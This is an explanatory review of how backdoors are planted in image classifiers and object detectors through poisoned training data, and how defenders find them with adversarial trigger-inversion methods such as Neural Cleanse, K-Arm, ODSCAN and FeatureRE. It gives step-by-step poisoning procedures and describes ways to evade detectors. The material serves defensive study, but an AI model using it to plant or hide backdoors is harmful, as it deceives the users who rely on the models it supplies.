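# Using adversarial attacks to reveal backdoored or poisoned neural networks: what hints the defender needs

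## Backdoors, adversarial perturbations and what a defender may know

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect. Few users train large networks themselves. Most pay a cloud service to do it or adapt a model they have downloaded, which gives a dishonest supplier the chance to plant a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on a road-sign detector. The backdoored detector was nearly as accurate on ordinary images as a clean one (89.3 percent against 90.0), but it misclassified 90.3 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

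A user who suspects a model is backdoored, here called the defender, can attack the model to look for the backdoor. Researchers already had methods for fooling neural networks with small, computed changes to the input. A backdoor's trigger is also a change to the input that fools the network, so the same methods may find it. How well this works depends on the defender's hints, meaning what they know about the backdoor or the model before testing starts.

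### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that turns an image into a score for each of several classes. Training adjusts the function's many internal values, called weights, to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels of the training images. An attacker who can alter some of the training images and labels can therefore alter the function.

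A simple case comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on searching for triggers one class at a time. The classifier sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, where the background is dark. Suppose the attacker wants every image with the square to come out as a 4. The procedure is short:

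1. Pick some of the training images at random (between 10 and 20 percent in the experiments of Wang and colleagues).
2. Stamp the white square on each of them.
3. Change their labels to 4, whatever digit they show.
4. Train the network on the mixture of stamped and untouched images.

Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two averages, which training makes as small as possible by choice of the weights $\theta$:

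$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{i=1}^{N_T} L(M_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{1}{N_P}\sum_{i=1}^{N_P} L(M_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y})$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network, $L$ the loss, $x_i$ an ordinary image with its true label $y_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ an image with the trigger and the attacker's label $\tilde{y}$. The average over the $N_T$ ordinary images keeps the model accurate. The average over the $N_P$ images with the trigger trains the model to classify images containing the square as the digit 4.

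The class $\tilde{y}$ is the target class, and the share of inputs that the trigger sends there is the attack success rate. For the digit classifier it was 99.90 percent. Accuracy on clean images was 98.54 percent, against 98.88 percent for a model of the same kind without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests the model on clean images could detect the backdoor only from a difference of about a third of a percentage point. Gu and colleagues, also using handwritten digits, found an even smaller effect: across 90 backdoored models, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. If the attack success rate covers all inputs, an image that already shows the target digit, 4, counts as a success, so careful evaluations exclude the target class.

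A backdoor's source classes are the classes whose images it is meant to divert. The white-square backdoor has nine, every digit except 4. Gu and colleagues instead built their 90 models with one source digit and one target digit each, covering every pair, and added an "all-to-all" version in which the trigger makes the network read each digit as the next one up. To restrict a backdoor to its source classes, an attacker can also put the trigger on images of other classes and leave their labels correct, so that the trigger alone no longer changes the output. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this technique in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on detecting backdoors. They also used triggers that worked only in one part of the image or only in one colour, and triggers with no location, such as a sepia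 tone over the whole picture.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong output. Nobody needs to have tampered with the model. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the problem is to find the change $r$ that solves

$$\max_r \; L(M_\theta(x+r), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|r\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

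In words, the goal is to make the loss as large as possible while keeping the change small. The norm $\|r\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the infinity norm, the most common choice, this is the largest change to any single pixel, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1. Under the 1-norm, it is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, which favours altering a few pixels a lot.

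The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. With the infinity norm it goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss.
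3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. Then return to step 2, until the loss stops rising.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection onto the allowed set around $x$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

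To make the network classify the image as a chosen class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and takes steps that lower the loss.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. A defender can therefore probably learn from a few restarts how vulnerable a model is to small changes of this kind. But if many unrelated perturbations work about equally well, the one a search finds may have nothing to do with a trigger. Mądry and colleagues also allow that there may be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient steps do not reach, and a planted trigger could be one of them.

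So far each perturbation belongs to one image. A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, ask for a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class that the model assigns to $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the change and $1-\delta$ is the share of images it has to fool. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current $v$ fails on an image, it adds the smallest extra change that would carry this image over a class boundary, then projects the sum back to the permitted size. They ran it on six networks trained for ordinary use on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. No pixel changed by more than 10 brightness levels, where the brightest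 point of an average image stands near 250, and the perturbations still fooled the networks on between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of images they had not used in the computation.

### Where the two meet

The white square on the digits is a universal perturbation. Stamping it on a dark corner amounts to adding 1 to the brightness of 16 pixels and nothing to the rest, and this one addition sends nearly every image to the class 4. It differs from the perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in having a fixed destination, since their measure counts any change of class. Wang and colleagues draw the consequence for detection. If a trigger sends all inputs to the target class, then the smallest perturbation that does the same cannot be larger than the trigger:

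$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|$$

with $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the smallest change that turns any input into class $t$ and $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger. This much is close to a tautology, because the trigger itself is one of the candidates. The practical method rests on a further assumption, that for classes without a backdoor the smallest such change is much larger. Searching by optimisation for a pattern that activates a suspected backdoor is called trigger inversion, and if the assumption holds, the inversion for the target class should end with a conspicuously small pattern.

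This has to be tested empirically, and there are reasons to doubt it. Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks by saying that an adversarial change made for one image does not work on others, but universal perturbations do work across images. They also tend to push the images they fool into a few dominant classes, although the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not require this. Some clean models thus have natural triggers, patterns that work like a planted trigger but that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that a patch that reliably causes misclassification could be a sign of either a planted backdoor or a natural trigger, and that they trained their test models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, to make the two easier to tell apart.

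The choice of norm also matters. The white square has a 1-norm of 16, which is small for an image of 784 pixels, but its infinity norm is 1, the largest possible. A projected gradient attack with an infinity-norm limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$ can therefore never produce it. The attack may still find a faint pattern, spread over the whole image, that has the same effect, and this pattern may or may not rely on the backdoor.

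### Flagging a model, finding a trigger, finding the trigger

Papers in this field often say that a method "detects" or "recovers" a backdoor, and the words cover achievements of quite different difficulty.

Flagging means deciding whether a model is backdoored, and it does not require a trigger. Fares and Nandakumar, for instance, score a model by how much its accuracy falls under adversarial perturbations, without reconstructing any trigger pattern.

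Finding a functional trigger means producing some pattern that activates the target behaviour often enough, whether or not the attacker planted it. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give an exact definition. Let $T_z$ be the transformation that applies candidate trigger $z$ to an input, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the target class. The success rate of the candidate, over inputs $X$ that do not belong to $t$, is

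$$g_f(z) = \Pr_X\left[f(T_z(X)) = t\right],$$

and the defender succeeds by returning any $z$ with $g_f(z) \ge \tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ fixed in advance.

Even a search that works perfectly by the standard of Hwang and Seok can fail to recover the planted trigger, the pattern that the attacker used. For the digit classifier, Wang and colleagues recovered a patch in the right corner, but its size was 12 and the original's was 16. Across their models of this type, the reconstructed triggers succeeded at least as often as the originals. They explain the difference in size by noting that the network need not have learned the exact shape of the square, and that the search penalises size, which removes pixels that contribute nothing.

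Which of these a defender needs depends on what they plan to do next. A buyer who can reject the model needs only a flag that it is suspect. Someone who has to repair the model can use a functional trigger, since training on correctly labelled images that carry it may weaken the backdoor. The planted trigger itself is useful for searching past inputs for signs that the attacker has used it. Finding a functional trigger does not prove that a model was backdoored, because natural triggers also occur in clean models.

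### The hints

Each hint removes something that the defender would otherwise have to search or guess.

- A defender who does not know the target class has to repeat the search for every class, which means ten searches for the digits and 1,283 for one of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues examined.
- Without the source classes, the defender has to guess which images to optimise on. For a known target among ten digits there are 511 possible sets of source classes, and a patch that diverts only the 7s will look like a failure in a search that averages over all nine other digits.
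- The trigger family is the set of possible triggers that a search covers, such as small patches, colour filters or image warps, and a defender who has to guess it may search the wrong set altogether. According to Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, earlier methods assumed a fixed pattern of pixels and failed on triggers such as a change of image style.
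- Clean samples are ordinary inputs known to be free of triggers, and without them the defender has to invent inputs and hope that the model treats them like real ones.
- Access to the weights (white-box access) supplies the gradient that steps 2 and 3 of projected gradient descent need. With access to outputs only (black-box access), the defender has to work out by trial which changes help, and this is harder when the model returns a bare class label than when it returns a probability for each class.
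- Reference models, known to be clean or known to be backdoored, show what normal and abnormal results look like; without them the defender has to guess how small a recovered patch, or how high a score, is suspicious.

Studies differ widely in what they assume the defender knows. Fares and Nandakumar assume no knowledge of the attack or the target model's design, only access to the model's outputs and a clean dataset 2 percent the size of the training data. Hwang and Seok give the defender the target class, the complete set of candidate triggers and a list of models that the suspect model could be, then count how many outputs are needed to find a working trigger. A success rate in one setting indicates what to expect in another only if the defender has the same hints in both.

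### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a score for each model, with higher values for greater suspicion, and the defender flags every model above some threshold. The true detection rate is the share of backdoored models that get a flag. The false detection rate, as Fares and Nandakumar define it, is the share of clean models that get one. (It is not the share of flags that are wrong.)

Suppose four backdoored models have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean models have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model, for a true detection rate of 75 percent and a false detection rate of 25 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false detection rate to zero, but it also lowers the true detection rate to 50 percent.

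The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. TrojAI made AUC its main measure after problems with cross entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams had been spending much of their effort adjusting and clipping their probabilities, even though their detectors already separated backdoored models from clean ones fairly well.

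AUC does not determine where to set the threshold, and a defender with one suspect model and no reference models has nothing to rank it against. Fares and Nandakumar report accuracy at the threshold that gives the fewest false detections, but choosing that threshold requires models whose status is known. These figures also do not depend on how common backdoors are. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI team built contained a backdoor. If only one in a hundred did, a detector with the example's rates at threshold 0.5 would flag about 255 out of 1,000 models, and only seven or eight of those would be backdoored.

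## Experiments that search for a trigger class by class

Most later trigger searches follow Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The defender needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but doesn't have to know the target class. They run trigger inversion for every class and flag the model if the patch found for one class is much smaller than the rest.

### One optimisation for each class

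A candidate trigger consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern $\Delta$ is a full-size image, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the pattern covers the original:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ locate the pixel and $c$ is the colour channel. The mask for the white square on the digits is 1 on 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two images. They are not necessary to represent the planted triggers, but they let the optimiser change the mask gradually by following the gradient.

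For a candidate target class $y_t$ and clean images $x$ from the other classes, the optimiser solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to $y_t$. The penalty is the sum of the mask values, which for an all-or-nothing mask is the number of replaced pixels. Without the penalty, the search would be useless because it could succeed for every class of every model by setting the whole mask to 1 and using a picture of the candidate class as the pattern. For example, any working digit classifier will output 4 if each image is replaced with a picture of a 4. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the model still assigns more than 99 percent of the images to the candidate class. They then compare the resulting patches, one per class, by size.

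### The outlier test

Suppose the ten searches on a digit classifier end with masks of size 60, 62, 65, 58, 61, 70, 66, 59, 63 and 12. Neural Cleanse quantifies how unusual the 12 is using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect.

1. The median of the ten sizes is 61.5.
2. The distances from the median are 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 8.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 49.5, and the median of these distances is 3.0.
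3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 4.45. The factor makes the figure comparable with a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this figure. For the last class it is 49.5/4.45, or about 11.1.

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The class with a mask of 70 has an index of 1.9, but it would not be flagged even if its mask were much larger, since a class that is unusually hard to reach isn't suspicious. If the index used the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only 2.8, because that outlier inflates the standard deviation.

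The test is relative, so a modest difference can be enough to flag a model. If the last mask had a size of 52, only a tenth below the next smallest, its index would be 2.1 and the defender would flag the model.

### Results and running times

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four of the backdoored models themselves, using a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The other two came from another team, whose attack tailors the trigger to particular neurons. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

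| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | Clean classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

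In the two models from the other team, the recovered patch was far smaller than the planted one and sat elsewhere in the image. It still worked as a trigger, but largely through different neurons, which affected repair. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30 percent of neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that responded most to the recovered patch, that patch's success rate fell to 10.1 percent, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3 percent of the time. Retraining on correctly labelled images with the recovered patch reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7 percent.

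The 23 false flags in YouTube Face cast some doubt on the threshold. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that a class has a more than 95 percent probability of being an outlier. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would fall that far below the median by chance, yet the clean version of the same model had none. The threshold is better treated as a rule of thumb that happened to separate these twelve models. It did worse on a larger and more varied set of models. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran Neural Cleanse on five-class models from the first TrojAI round and got the right verdict for 72 percent of them, with an AUC of 0.73. They attributed this to small natural triggers, which a thorough search often finds in clean classes. That explanation is plausible, although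 they were proposing a competing method.

The comparison also fails when the planted trigger is large. On the 32-by-32-pixel traffic sign images, the target class's mask no longer stood out from the others once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. The comparison can detect larger triggers in models with more classes, because sending so many different kinds of image to one clean class takes a bigger patch. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39 percent of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18 percent for the digits. The comparison also assumes most classes are clean. When more than eight of the 43 traffic sign classes had their own backdoors, the searches still recovered the right triggers, but small masks were too common to count as outliers.

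A search took 14.6 seconds per class on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for the whole model on one graphics card. A full scan would take up to 17 days for the two largest models. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped every search after about ten steps, ranked the classes by mask size, and finished the searches only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, which they used to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and left the target's index almost unchanged (3.92 against 3.91).

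### What the target class is worth

A defender who already knows the target class can skip the other 1,282 searches and find a patch in 15 seconds. That may be enough to repair the model. To decide whether the model is backdoored, however, they also need to judge whether the patch is small, which requires comparing it with patches for other classes (for example, a mask of size 12 with masks of size 60).

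The defender can compare the suspected target class with other classes in the same model. Searching for triggers for the suspected class and 100 random ones would take about 25 minutes on YouTube Face. This would also be a fairer test than the full scan because the defender has to judge only one class, so the 23 false flags in other classes would no longer matter.

The defender can instead compare the mask with those from other models. Shen and colleagues flag a model if its smallest mask is below a fixed limit. They set this limit at 300 for all TrojAI models after trying several values on 20 clean and 20 backdoored ones. With a fixed limit, one search is enough for a verdict, but the defender now needs a different hint, a suitable limit, which depends on image size and the kind of model. For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues used 350.

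### Backdoors with a single source class

All this assumes that the trigger works on every class. If it only makes the network classify 7s as 4s, the backdoor helps with only a ninth of the images in the search, and the mask may be as large as for a clean class.

The remedy is to search each pair of source and target class separately. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit model and it worked. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built their whole method on it. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ pairs, so the number of searches for a model with 100 classes depends on the hints as follows, leaving aside any extra searches for comparison:

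| What the defender knows | Trigger works on all classes | Trigger works on one source class |
|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 100 | 9,900 |
| Target class | 1 | 99 |
| Source and target class | 1 | 1 |

The defender can search one source class at a time instead of trying every possible set of classes. For example, a search on the 7s alone should find a trigger that diverts the 3s, the 5s and the 7s.

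Xiang and colleagues look for a perturbation $v$ that they add to the image without a mask. For each pair of source and target classes, they start from $v = 0$ and take gradient steps that raise the target's average probability on source images. They stop as soon as 80 percent of these images are classified as the target. Since $v$ grows from zero, its final size is roughly the smallest that works.

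Their test for outliers is more careful than the anomaly index. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and a backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine of them. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal $r$ of each perturbation's size, so that suspiciously small perturbations become large values, and set the nine largest aside. They fit a Gamma distribution to the other 81 and ask how likely a clean model would be to produce a maximum as high as the one they observed:

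$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

$G(r_{\max})$ is the probability that a single clean pair stays below the observed maximum. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, which the fixed threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse does not do. When the fit included all 90 pairs instead of leaving out the suspicious ones, detection of one group of backdoored models fell from 92 to 48 percent. A defender who knew the target class would know which nine pairs to leave out.

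The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 models for each condition. In one condition, a faint chessboard pattern made the models classify cars as trucks. In another, the same pattern made them classify all nine other classes as trucks. Neural Cleanse detected every model in which the pattern affected nine classes, but only 16 percent of those in which it affected one. The pair search detected 100 and 92 percent, respectively. At the usual 5 percent threshold, none of its variants raised a false alarm on the 25 clean models, whereas Neural Cleanse with its default settings flagged 16 percent of them. Other settings raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate to 64 percent when the pattern affected one class, but also raised its false alarm rate to 28 percent. Both conditions used the same pattern, so Neural Cleanse's wrong assumption about the source classes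 probably caused most of its failures.

Xiang and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on cars often also caused images of some other classes to be misclassified. In every miss in the single-source chessboard group, the search identified the right target but the wrong source, which was one of these other classes.

In a ten-class model, searching all 90 pairs of source and target class need not take longer than Neural Cleanse's ten searches, one per target class. Each step of Neural Cleanse processes images from all $K-1$ other classes, while each step of a pair search processes images from one. With $N$ images per class and $T$ steps per search, both methods require $2NTK(K-1)$ backward passes through the network. The pair search was faster, at 698 seconds per model against 912 for Neural Cleanse, probably because a patch for a single source class is easier to find. But the number of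 passes is equal only if the defender gives each pair search a correspondingly small batch of images. If every search takes the same time, the 9,900 pair searches for a 100-class model take 99 times as long as 100 Neural Cleanse searches.

### Choosing which class to search next

Scanning every pair of classes soon takes too long as the number of classes grows. According to Shen and colleagues, Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model with 23 classes within 15 hours. A pair-by-pair scan of a 1,000-class ImageNet model was still incomplete after two weeks.

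Stopping the search early and keeping only the most promising classes is risky, because the search may progress slowly at first for the true target class. In one 14-class model, the target's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so this shortcut discarded it. Over four TrojAI rounds, the shortcut's average accuracy was only 58 percent. Shen and colleagues instead treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In their method, K-Arm, each arm is one candidate target class or one pair of classes.

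1. Every arm gets two short rounds of optimisation, each of which has to produce a smaller working patch than before.
2. Each arm then receives a score with two parts. One is the speed at which its mask has been shrinking, and the other is $10^5$ divided by the current mask size. Early on, when all the masks are large, the speed matters more; later the size does.
3. The arm with the best score usually gets the next round. With a probability of 30 percent the choice is random, so that a slow starter can still catch up.
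4. The scan ends when a mask falls below the fixed limit or the time runs out.

The fixed limit saves a lot of work here because K-Arm can abandon the searches for clean classes as soon as they stop making progress, whereas an outlier test requires those searches to finish.

Two additions matter as much as the bandit. The first screens classes before any optimisation. Because the attacker trained the model to give the target label to images of other things, the target's score tends to be somewhat raised even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a class as a possible target only if its score is among the top 25 percent on at least 65 percent of the clean images (90 percent for a pair). For ImageNet this left about 20 of 1,000 candidates. The second addition checks for natural triggers. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch is enough to turn either into the other. A backdoor normally works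 in one direction only, so K-Arm favours pairs in which the reverse search produces a much larger mask.

On models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, the bandit alone reached 79 percent accuracy in an average of 1,773 seconds per model. Screening cut the time to 138 seconds and the accuracy to 78 percent. Adding the check for natural triggers doubled the time to 278 seconds but raised accuracy to 89 percent. Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds on these models. Reese and colleagues put the saving in scanning time at 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner. The time saved grows with the number of candidates. On the five-class models of the first round, K-Arm took 276 seconds and Neural Cleanse 624, a saving of only 56 percent.

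K-Arm does not always find the target class. In a sample of 100 backdoored models from each round, the target class had the smallest mask in 60 to 70 percent of cases after the first two rounds of optimisation, and in about 90 percent at the end. The screening step can also be manipulated. Shen and colleagues trained ten models to evade it, and detection fell from 100 to 40 percent at the strongest setting that left a working backdoor. The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, from 80 to 65.5 percent, which a buyer would probably notice.

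### Object detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class. Backdoors in detectors are also more varied. A trigger may make the detector miss a pedestrian, report an object that isn't there, or shift a box to one side. A defender without hints has to guess the target class, where the trigger goes and which box it affects.

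Cheng, Shen and colleagues calculate in *ODSCAN* that a 300 by 300 pixel image contains about two billion possible boxes. With $N$ classes and $B$ boxes, they count $N \times B \times B$ combinations before the search for the patch itself begins. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes.

ODSCAN narrows the search by placing the trigger only on or near existing objects, because a patch far away rarely has a reliable effect. It also ignores most of the two billion boxes. A typical detector classifies a fixed set of 8,732 boxes and leaves nearly all of them out of its output as background. When Cheng and colleagues drew 100 boxes at random, most overlapped well with one from this set. When a box appears to shift, one box in the set has changed from object to background and another from background to object, and both changes are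 ordinary misclassifications.

ODSCAN first sticks random patches on objects, records which other classes gain the most, and keeps the five most promising pairs of source and target class. It then optimises a patch for a few steps to push all boxes near the object towards the target class. Boxes connected with the backdoor soon show higher confidence than the rest, and the search continues with those, so ODSCAN doesn't have to guess in advance which box the trigger affects.

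A scan took 431 seconds on average in a later TrojAI round. Across all the attacks Cheng and colleagues tested, ODSCAN was right about 94 percent of models, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from image classification. ODSCAN succeeds partly because it uses a hint about the trigger family, searching only for polygons, the shape of the triggers in TrojAI. This helps because some of these backdoors respond only to a patch of nearly the right shape.

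Newer tests suggest that the assumptions behind the shortcuts don't always hold. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN's accuracy was 50 percent in every test with attacks on whole scenes, which is no better than guessing if half the models are backdoored. On another 360 models, which included attacks that Cheng and colleagues say ODSCAN can handle, its average AUC was 0.58. These figures come from the developers of a rival detector, who also used some newer model designs, so they may understate what ODSCAN could achieve with adjustments. Still, a search limited to areas near existing objects would probably miss a backdoor that works differently.

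### Why gradient steps reach the trigger

It isn't obvious that these searches should work. A planted trigger is one pattern among an astronomical number of possible ones, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. If the model reacted only to the exact trigger, the slope would be zero almost everywhere and the search would have no direction to follow.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, attribute the success of trigger inversion to a low change rate around inputs that carry the trigger, meaning that the model's output changes only slowly as such an input changes. If the white square is gradually faded from full brightness to nothing, a network with a low change rate keeps outputting 4 through much of the fade, and the region of working patterns around the planted trigger is wide. A search that starts elsewhere then has a good chance of reaching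 the edge of this region, where the slope leads inwards.

Xiang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They planted a chessboard pattern with a 2-norm (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) of 1.2. Their search recovered the same chessboard with a norm of about 0.1, and this weaker pattern still diverted 80 percent of the images. The small patches that Wang and colleagues recovered from Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark also show that a model can respond to much more than the planted trigger. However, an attacker can weaken the response to these other patterns, so a gradient search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

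### Searching with outputs only

A defender with black-box access has to estimate the slope from the model's answers. One standard method adds small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_q$ to the candidate trigger $v$ and observes what each does to the loss $L$:

$$\nabla L(v) \approx \frac{1}{q\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big(L(v+\sigma u_k) - L(v)\big)\,u_k$$

The next step moves toward the changes that lower the loss, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. For the digit images, a mask and a pattern for 784 pixels contain 1,568 numbers. A defender with the weights can get the slope for all of them from one backward pass per image. Without the weights, testing each number separately on 100 clean images would take 156,800 queries for a single step. Randomly changing all the numbers at once takes fewer queries, but the estimate is noisy and the search needs more steps.

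Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed with their detector B3D that trigger inversion is still possible under these conditions. Like Neural Cleanse, B3D runs one search per class, but it uses a gradient-free optimiser. Knowing the target class therefore saves the same share of the work as before, and each search avoided would have taken more computation.

The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search. On 100 images it changes only in steps of one percentage point, and it stays at zero for every candidate trigger that diverts no images, even one that comes close. DeBackdoor (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a smoothed version of the success rate that scores near misses above candidates with no effect. It needs only the model's outputs, but it starts from templates of possible attacks, so the defender has to make up for the missing gradient with some idea of what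 the trigger looks like.

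## Experiments that vary the trigger family and the clean samples

DeBackdoor starts from templates because it has no gradient, but a search with full access to the weights also depends on an assumption about what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse searches for small, fixed patches. This suits a white square or a yellow sticky note, but attackers have since used many triggers that look nothing like that.

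### Two ways to miss a trigger

The planted trigger can be among the patterns a search covers and still not stand out as unusually small. Suppose an attacker blends a fixed picture into every digit image at 10 percent strength. A mask of 0.1 on all 784 pixels represents this trigger exactly, but its values add up to 78.4, more than the masks of the clean classes in the example with ten searches. The penalty on mask size therefore steers the search away from the planted trigger, and the defender depends on some smaller pattern also activating the backdoor.

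Other triggers lie outside the family. A colour filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's colour. A warp stretches the image slightly, which shifts its contents. In both cases, the difference between the altered image and the original varies from image to image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues measured how much this matters, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of four attacks. K-Arm, which searches for patches, flagged all 20 models with a patch trigger, none of the 20 with a colour filter, nine of the 20 with a warp, and two of the 20 in which a second network generated a different trigger for each image. It raised no false alarms, so its accuracy on the colour-filter attack was 50 percent. Wang, Mei and colleagues were proposing a rival method and ran K-Arm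 with its default settings, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap between 20 detections and none.

Searches for text triggers have the same weakness. In the tests of *CSO-LLM* (2026), the detector PICCOLO could not search for the trigger "mb" because "mb" was not in its list of tokens.

### Constraints on internal features

The rival method, FeatureRE, relies mainly on an assumption about the network's internal activations instead of the trigger's pixels. Whatever a trigger looks like, the network has to recognise it in many different images and ignore the rest of their content. Some neurons in a late layer should therefore take nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present. Wang, Mei and colleagues describe the set of all activations with these fixed values as a hyperplane, and they search for it together with an image transformation that produces activations on it.

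They split the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part $A$, which turns an image into features, and a second part $B$, which turns features into class scores. The search solves

$$\min_{F,m} \; L\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m \odot t),\, y_t\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the features of a clean image, $m$ is a mask that selects some of them, $t$ holds the values to put in their place, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $y_t$ is the candidate target class. $F$ is itself a neural network, which can redraw the whole image. One round goes as follows:

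1. Transform a batch of clean images with $F$ and compute their features.
2. Average the selected features over the batch to get $t$.
3. Paste $t$ into the features of the untransformed images, and compute the loss for the target class.
4. Adjust $F$, and then $m$, to lower the loss. Add a penalty if $F$ changes the images too much, if the selected features vary too much between transformed images, or if $m$ selects more than 5 percent of all features.

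After the last round, the defender flags the model if it classifies more than 80 percent of images as the target class once the features are pasted in. FeatureRE repeats the search for every pair of source and target class, so knowing either class rules out as many searches as it does when the defender searches for patches pair by pair.

FeatureRE averaged 93 percent accuracy over six groups of models, 23 percentage points above K-Arm. In the CIFAR-10 groups, it detected all 20 models with patches, 18 with filters, 18 with warps and 19 with a separate trigger for each image. It wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in each group. K-Arm's accuracy was slightly higher in the patch group (100 percent against 98), so its narrower search did at least as well where its assumption held.

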